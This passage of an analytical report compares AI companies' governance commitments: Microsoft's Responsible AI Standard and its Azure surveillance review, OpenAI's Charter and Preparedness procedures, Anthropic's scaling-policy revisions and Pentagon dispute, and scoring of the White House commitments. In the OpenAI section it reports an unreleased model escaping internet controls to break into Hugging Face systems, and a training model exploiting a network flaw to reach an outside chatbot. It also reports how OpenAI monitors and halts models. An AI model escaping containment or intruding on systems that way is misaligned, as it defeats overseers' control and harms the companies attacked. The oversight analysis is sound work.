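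The team chooses the maximum gap in selection rates between groups, and whether to express it in absolute or relative terms. Suppose an employer shortlists 4% of group A and 2% of group B. The gap is 2 percentage points, which is within a 5-point limit, but applicants from group A are twice as likely to be shortlisted. A ranking has no selection rate until the employer decides how many people to interview, so the team has to guess a cut-off for its tests. The gap may be much wider at the cut-off the employer uses.

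A separate goal on quality of service, F1, could require the tool to work about equally well for each group. That requirement can conflict with equal selection rates when the groups' base rates differ. Microsoft does not rank the two goals. It acknowledges that narrowing a gap may appear to affect a system's performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such trade-offs". It tells the team to consult its lawyer (F2.6).

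The team must also document how well the tool's output represents the intended concept, which here is being qualified for the job (A3.2), and define acceptable error rates (RS1.1). It must test a near-release version in realistic conditions to see whether recruiters can oversee the tool (A5.4 and A5.6), including whether they know when to override it and are aware that people tend to rely too much on such rankings (A5.2).

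Microsoft must tell customers about the tool's intended uses and limitations (T2.2) and any remaining differences in selection rates (F2.9). If the tool is a platform service, on which customers build their own products, this information goes into a document called a Transparency Note. The employer therefore learns about the differences, but the Standard does not require anyone to tell the applicants.

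No requirement names a person who must approve the release itself. The team must update and review its impact assessment before each new release stage, presumably with the same reviewers. After release, it must repeat its fairness tests on a schedule it chooses (F2.8 and RS3.5), keep a plan for withdrawing the system, including how long withdrawal would take (RS2.3), and refer unresolved problems to the Office of Responsible AI (RS3.9).

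### When the tool misses a target

The consequences of failing a test vary from goal to goal:

| Problem | Required response |
|---|---|
| Evidence does not support an intended use (A3.7) | Drop the use and tell customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system |
| People cannot oversee or interpret the system well enough (A5.7, T1.6) | Agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it |
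| Selection rates differ by more than the maximum (F2.6, F2.7, F2.9) | Reassess the design, document any "justifiable factors" and inform customers |
| The system fails within its normal operating range (RS1.8) | Work on the failures; if it still misses the criteria, reassess the intended uses |
| A sensitive use with extra quality requirements misses its criteria (RS3.4) | The Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed |

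Only the last of these gives the final decision to someone outside the team. The plan for a gap in human oversight has no deadline, so a tool could go on sale while the team is still managing the problem.

The fairness goal is the most permissive. If the hiring tool's gap is 21 points and the team's own maximum was 10, the team has to reassess the design, but F2 does not forbid release if the gap remains. The team documents the factors that justify the gap and informs customers. Microsoft gives background noise in speech recognition as an example of a justifiable factor for quality of service, but it gives no example for allocating opportunities, where a justification is much more contentious. The engineer might cite the groups' different base rates, but people who distrust the data on who is qualified would reject it, and Microsoft does not specify who decides.

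There is a reasonable case for allowing documented misses. If missing a target always blocked release, teams would protect themselves by setting targets too loose to miss. A team that can explain a miss is freer to set an ambitious target. But this works only if someone other than the team judges the explanation. The reviewers of the impact assessment could do this. Microsoft already requires teams to consult them after missing targets for human oversight, and it could easily have required the same in F2.

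Version 2 has no procedure for granting exceptions. The closest equivalent applies when a sensitive use does not meet its criteria, in which case the Office of Responsible AI decides what happens. That decision can include changing the criteria, provided that the team documents the change. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the published text, so its employees may have had fuller instructions on this point.

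Outsiders have few ways to check whether Microsoft follows the Standard. The company has published the assessment template, a guide to completing it and Transparency Notes, but it does not have to publish completed assessments or let outside auditors read them. The published text does not specify what happens to a team that skips a requirement. Microsoft calls the Standard a "living document" and can change it without notice. Version 2 therefore sets much stronger requirements for engineers than a page of principles would, but it is hardly any stronger on the consequences of a breach.

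### The rewritten Standard

Microsoft has since "re-engineered" the Standard, according to its 2026 transparency report. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

The new version separates the duties of developers from those of deployers. If Microsoft sells the hiring tool, its Developer Chapter applies, even if the team built the tool for a single employer. If Microsoft's own recruiters bought a similar tool from another company, they would come under the Deployer Chapter, which earlier versions did not have. According to Microsoft's summary, a deployer's duties include assessing the supplier's documentation, reviewing the risks of the particular deployment, monitoring the tool and informing users.

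Developers now have different requirements for models, platform services and applications. This helps with the problem of many hands, because those who train a language model, those who run the platform and those who build a hiring tool on top each have duties that fit their own part. For each kind of product, developers must first "know" the technology, which means working out which features or uses call for further assessment.

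Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that "core" requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios. These scenarios include frontier models, AI agents, and sensitive interactions, such as open-ended conversations in which a chatbot remembers the user from one session to the next. For sensitive interactions, teams must use techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new technology without rewriting the rest.

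Agents can appear in any of the three kinds of product, so Microsoft treats them as a scenario rather than a fourth kind. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive-use review before its general release in June 2026. Users must approve every action that sends or modifies content, unless they gave permission in their original instructions. That exception could be large, since a request to "rearrange my week and let everyone know" might count as permission for dozens of emails. The agent also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but it does not say higher than what or give any rates.

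Microsoft describes the new Standard in the report but doesn't reproduce it, and the full text does not appear to be public. Outsiders can't tell whether a team may still release a hiring tool that exceeds its own maximum gap, or who now decides whether a factor is justifiable. They also won't be able to follow the regular updates Microsoft plans to make to the requirements. The new rules may well be better for engineers than version 2, but outsiders know less about them.

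### What Microsoft's figures count

Microsoft reports that it trained nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in responsible AI. Among its own employees, 99% completed the latest training on business conduct, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. Neither figure shows whether anyone built a system differently afterwards.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive-use cases and nearly 2,500 cases involving generative AI products or features, the latter averaging about ten every working day. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom projects for particular customers. Microsoft has received over 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, so nearly a quarter of them arrived in that year.

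These figures measure the reviewers' workload. Microsoft does not report with them how many products the reviewers refused, delayed or substantially changed, or how often teams missed their own release criteria. Even a rough statement would help, such as the one Google made about the outcomes of its reviews in 2022.

The report's case studies are more informative. In one, the team testing the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it might depict children even when the user had not asked for them, such as when the prompt was about people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

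Oversight of the programme is mostly internal. A Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly, and a board committee follows progress. Ten outside firms with general expertise tested Microsoft's systems over the year, as did eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. But testing a system for weaknesses does not establish whether its developers followed the Standard.

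### Retiring emotion recognition

When it announced version 2, Microsoft said it would retire features of Azure Face, its face-analysis service, that inferred people's emotions from their expressions, along with those that inferred gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It attributed the decision to its work to align the service with the Standard.

The relevant goal, fitness for purpose, requires a team to document how well a system's output represents the intended concept. Microsoft's experts pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are. They also doubted that inferences from faces would hold across regions and demographic groups, and saw heightened privacy risks. Better engineering would not have solved the problem of definition, because a team needs an adequate definition of emotions to measure how accurately a system detects them.

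This is good evidence that a written requirement can remove a product from sale. Without one, few companies would ask whether the thing a working feature is meant to detect can be detected at all. The evidence is limited, though, because Microsoft chose the case to advertise the new Standard and did not disclose how much the features earned. The scientific argument also applies much better to emotions than to facial hair, and Microsoft explained only the decision on emotions in detail.

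Microsoft said it would not provide "open-ended API access" to technology that infers emotions from faces, which leaves room for controlled uses. It promised to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions, including those that don't use faces, but did not rule them out.

In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. An academic study had found in March 2020 that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. The study led Microsoft to hire a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and later build the lessons into the Standard's fairness goals.

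### The Israeli military unit

Microsoft could withdraw emotion recognition because it was the company's own product. Cloud storage is harder to police because customers decide what to store.

In May 2025, after employee concerns and media reports, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review of its work for the Israeli military. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Fortune noted that Microsoft neither named the outside firm nor released the firm's report.

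On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) says the unit allegedly collected and analysed millions of calls a day. On 15 August Microsoft commissioned a second review from the law firm Covington & Burling. The same month, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by the unit.

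Microsoft based this decision on its terms of service, which prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had followed two principles: it does not provide technology for such surveillance, and it respects its customers' privacy. He described the first as more than two decades old, which makes it much older than the Responsible AI Standard. He mentioned neither the Standard nor the six AI principles.

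That is understandable, because version 2 governs how Microsoft builds AI systems, not how it rents out storage. The AI principles had a small indirect role. Microsoft's AI Code of Conduct, which binds customers, requires responsible practices such as human oversight, and the company had cited it in May. But the rule that mattered in September was a specific contractual prohibition, which Microsoft could enforce by switching off services. Google reportedly has much weaker powers under its Nimbus contract with the Israeli government.

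The two principles Smith cited are in tension. To respect its customer's privacy, Microsoft did not open any of the ministry's files. Instead, it searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that nobody examined what the stored data contained.

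Press reports were decisive for the second review. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Disables Some Israeli Use on ‘Mass Surveillance’ Rules* (2025) says that they spurred it, and Microsoft explained that the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". Employees' influence is harder to measure. Their concerns helped bring about the first review, which found nothing, and their protests kept up the pressure during the second, but Smith credited the reporting and not the protests. Employees probably made Microsoft more willing to investigate, but the company still needed the journalists' specific allegations to know where to look.

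The decision may have had little practical effect on the unit. The unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft acted, according to a Guardian report extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions.

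Covington's review ended in June 2026 with the same findings as in September. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* confirms that the two principles Smith had cited also guided the lawyers. A month earlier, EFF and four other rights groups had asked Microsoft to release the findings and to suspend business linked to serious human rights abuses. EFF also complained that outsiders had to infer whether the reported firing of Microsoft's general manager in Israel was connected to the investigation. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's published account does not mention staff departures in Israel. In August, a year after the encampment, its organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties with the Israeli military.

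*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft has promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts with national security agencies, and that it will examine how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A review before signing can catch a customer who announces a harmful purpose, but the ministry was buying ordinary services on what Microsoft called a "standard commercial" basis. Checks during the contract would be more useful. The second review found its evidence in Microsoft's own business records without opening customer files, so the company could routinely examine the same kinds of records for its military and intelligence customers and still keep its promise on privacy.

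## OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's limits on use and scaling

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises that apply in specific situations. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but it left this promise out of a new set of principles in 2026. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and it dropped that promise in 2026. However, Anthropic kept its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and weapons, even when the Pentagon punished it for doing so.

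### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter is a one-page statement of how the company intends to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the Charter resembles other companies' principles. For example, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but doesn't explain how much concentration is undue. It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity can't complain or sue as a doctor's patient can.

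The promise about competition is much more unusual. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

| Question | OpenAI's promise to stop competing |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | OpenAI as a whole |
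| To do what? | Stop competing and start assisting, with details left to "case-by-case agreements" |
| By what measure? | Whether the other project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI; a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years |
| Who judges? | No answer |
| What follows a breach? | No answer |
| How can the text be changed? | No answer |

If OpenAI's forecasters gave a rival a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, that would meet the example in the Charter, but OpenAI's managers could still decide that the rival is not safety-conscious enough. They could also conclude that OpenAI itself has a 60% chance, so the rival will not get there "before we do". An engineer who thinks OpenAI should stop competing would have to persuade the managers on both points, and they would have the most to lose if OpenAI stopped.

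Some of this vagueness was unavoidable, because OpenAI could not have drafted terms for cooperating with a company that might not exist yet (Anthropic was founded three years later). But it could have named a judge, such as a panel of outside forecasters, or promised to publish its own estimates each year.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, they omit the Charter's promise to stop competing and mention AGI twice, down from twelve times in the Charter. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the change on competition a "180-degree shift" and says the new text implies that OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to.

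OpenAI has not clearly repealed the Charter, which was still on its website after the new principles appeared. An employee could still quote the promise, but her manager could reply that the newer statement takes precedence. The promise was also legally fragile. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, compared several arrangements for the company in its *November update* and wrote that under one of them the promise would not survive "by default".

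### What OpenAI writes about

The Charter mentions safety several times but never uses the word "ethics", and OpenAI's later writing follows the same pattern. Wilfley and colleagues collected the 424 articles on OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words for 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases into themes, and then checked by hand how OpenAI used the word "ethics".

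Of the 16 web articles that contained the word "ethics", 11 used it once and none used it more than three times. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of his previous job at Uber. The word was more common in OpenAI's research papers, appearing in some form in 31 of the 180 reviewed. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text. Mentions of risk rose from 45 in 2022 to 386 in 2024.

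The researchers connect this pattern with ethics-washing, but it could also be evidence against it, because a company that wanted to look ethical would presumably use the word more often. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI sees its duties mainly as preventing accidents and misuse. This view leaves out questions such as who should gain from AI and who may lose work because of it, although it is easier to write checkable rules about accidents than about justice.

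### OpenAI's procedures for dangerous models

OpenAI's most checkable rules came after an accident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

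In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

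OpenAI had started to act before it was certain. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures were expensive, and they are good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a company does.

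In November, OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most detailed account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and reviews the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage. During research, the model has no internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers. During internal deployment, staff can use the model for real work, and it may have access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

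Ideally, each training run would also have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run's risks are acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write these. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But it describes full safety cases as a goal, "an aspirational north star".

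The most precise rule is about stopping a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts output if the system itself fails. An outsider with access to the logs could check the 35-second limit.

An incident in September suggests that deciding how to respond takes longer than detecting the problem. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that when its software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this was such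 an alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers.

Insiders make nearly all the judgments in this system. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, so an engineer who saw the September alert would not have to rely on her manager to raise it. If people disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

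### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied its safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. It based the policy on "if-then" commitments. If tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

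The most demanding part of the original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. An outsider would need Anthropic's test results to check whether it complied, but the requirement was far more definite than anything in OpenAI's Charter.

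The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy was precise enough for the company to tell when it had broken the rules. After a year, Anthropic reported several shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic judged its own breach and responded by relaxing the rule.

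The main changes since then are:

| Date | Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Evaluations every six months instead of three | Loosened |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Added |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Duty to pause | Dropped |
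| February 2026 | 3.0 | Some stricter safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Loosened |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some outside review | Added |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Added |

Anthropic slightly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to a model. It may have had good technical reasons, since insiders are very hard to defend against. But a standard does little to constrain a company that can change it shortly before having to meet it.

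Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and the current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company publishes each old version, usually with the changes marked, so the policy's history is much easier to follow than that of any principles discussed so far. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained powers in April, is a group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors.

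### Why Anthropic dropped the duty to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was that the thresholds were harder to measure than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high either. More powerful models become available before longer laboratory trials produce results.

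Anthropic also said governments had been slow to act. It had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to take precautions together, but an uncertain test result was weak grounds for doing so. It also thought one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, and cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

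An executive put the commercial side more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is partly reasonable, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its place. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

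The person who led the rewrite answered this objection in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always allowed for revisions in the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post nevertheless accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it had committed to pause even if other developers did not.

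A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic employees had told them they would revise the policy as they learned more. The commenter called this "drastically different" from following it only if every other company did the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any lab's safety promises.

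Anthropic did not break the rules for changing the policy, because it had reserved the right to change it. But people had relied on the duty to pause, and some may have chosen to work there because of it. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by stating the condition about competitors in the same sentence as the duty.

The new version is not weaker in every respect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The roadmap's goals are non-binding, but some are easier to check than the old thresholds. One was for Anthropic to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this work in October 2026,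 after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. An engineer can learn more about what to do from a dated goal with a defined comparison than from a binding duty whose trigger nobody can measure. However, Anthropic still assesses its own progress and can change a goal it expects to miss.

### A pause without a promise

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy no longer required a pause, but Anthropic had clarified in April that it could still choose to pause.

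The November pause supports Anthropic's claim that it can act responsibly without a fixed rule. But the pause covers general release, whereas the original duty covered training, and a model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's July accident showed. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it chooses, and an engineer who thinks it has ended too soon has no published duty to cite.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slower pace and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push its rivals to adopt them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first RSP, which is some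 evidence for this effect. But if rivals copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also follow its decision to drop that promise.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, it refused to give up two limits on how the Pentagon could use its model, Claude. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which would have removed both limits.

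Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, though he accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

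The Pentagon's argument is strongest in an emergency, when a commander cannot stop to ask a company what its terms mean. But if the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the limits would have done little to restrict it.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage government systems. The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing the contract would, because other military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

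Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for expressing its views. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final judgment, and at that stage Anthropic was protected from only one of the two designations.

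### What OpenAI accepted and then renegotiated

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied much more on existing law. After criticism from the public and its own staff, it renegotiated the section on surveillance within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed.

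| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's first wording | OpenAI's renegotiated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No announced change |

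The word "unconstrained" made the original ban very weak, because almost any official programme has some constraint, even if only a form that an analyst has to fill in. The renegotiated wording is much better because it covers purchased data. But it bans only intentional surveillance, so the Pentagon could still say it had collected information on Americans by accident while watching foreigners.

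The contract requires human control of a weapon only if a law or policy written by the government does. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. It also said it would run its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances, whereas Google later agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. OpenAI's arrangements might let it notice a breach, but Lawfare's objection still applies because the Pentagon is the first to decide what the law allows.

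### Precision, waiver and cost

Breaches are easier to detect when a commitment is precise. Anthropic knew that it was three days late because its policy set an interval, while nobody could establish that OpenAI had broken its promise to stop competing. But precision alone does not make a commitment last. Anthropic's duty to pause was more definite than OpenAI's promise, and it lasted less than three years.

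It matters more who can waive a promise. OpenAI could leave its promise out of its new principles, and Anthropic could remove its duty to pause, without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon could not remove Anthropic's contractual limits on its own. It had to get the company's agreement or take its business elsewhere, and its attempt to force the company to agree ended up in court. OpenAI's renegotiation also required both parties' consent, and it made the limit stronger. For the same reason, Anthropic's safety policy would be harder to weaken if the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve every change to a threshold, in addition to approving outside reviewers.

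The sacrifice required to keep a promise is harder to assess. OpenAI's promise to help a rival would have required it to stop competing just when winning seemed most valuable. Anthropic's duty to pause had no time limit, so a pause could have lasted until the company solved a problem that RAND thinks no company can solve alone. Neither company's newest text includes such an open-ended promise. Both have made large sacrifices that they could estimate better, such as OpenAI's two-week pause and its extra spending on monitoring. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon fits this pattern less well, because the company knew the value of the contract but could not know how far the government would go in response.

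With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence. But it suggests that a company would be more likely to keep a promise to pause for a fixed period, such as 60 days, whenever an outside evaluator found that a model had crossed a threshold. Managers could budget for the delay, and engineers would know who could order it and when it would end.

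## The White House commitments of 2023 and how companies scored

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were voluntary, and the government could not enforce them as it can a Pentagon contract. Sixteen companies eventually made essentially the same eight commitments, so outsiders can compare how well each has kept them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the commitments, in July 2023. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. Apple followed in July 2024, as it prepared to release its Apple Intelligence features. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) reported that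 experts were sceptical of pledges without enforcement.

### Precise promises and vague ones

President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Some of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) were concrete. Companies agreed to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Companies also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests, and to examine whether models could copy themselves.

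Other promises are much looser. Companies said they would "work toward" sharing information about risks, and would work with standards bodies "as appropriate". In the seventh commitment, the vaguest, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could claim to protect children by blocking sexual images of them, by restricting how young children use its chatbot, or by donating to a charity.

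The July text also had a narrow scope. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If a company released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, the commitment to publish reports would not apply. By September the White House had changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the commitments could cover new models from signatories that might never overtake OpenAI.

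The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Of the six questions, the text answers who is bound and sometimes what they must do, but it doesn't assign anyone to judge compliance or set a consequence for a breach.

### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven for each commitment. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. They gave each company one point or none on each indicator, making 480 decisions in all.

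The researchers accepted as evidence only what companies had disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because companies earned about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 cases by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Engineers at 16 companies with products to release would probably disagree about the same wording at least as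 often.

### "Protecting children" as a yes-or-no question

The researchers first asked whether each company takes steps to protect children. That question was too vague to score, so they wrote a criterion saying that the company should work with organisations such as Thorn or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to combat child sexual abuse material, and should design services and release tools that make AI harder to misuse for exploiting children. Funding outside research was not enough to meet the criterion.

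The researchers then looked for documents. Microsoft, for example, earned the point for its partnership with Thorn, while Apple, IBM and Nvidia received no point because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies passed.

This improves on the original phrase because a critic can now dispute the criterion or the evidence for a particular company. But the criterion leaves out much of what a parent might mean by protecting children, such as whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 12-year-old to talk to every night. A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how much each company did, since one partnership can score the same as a large programme.

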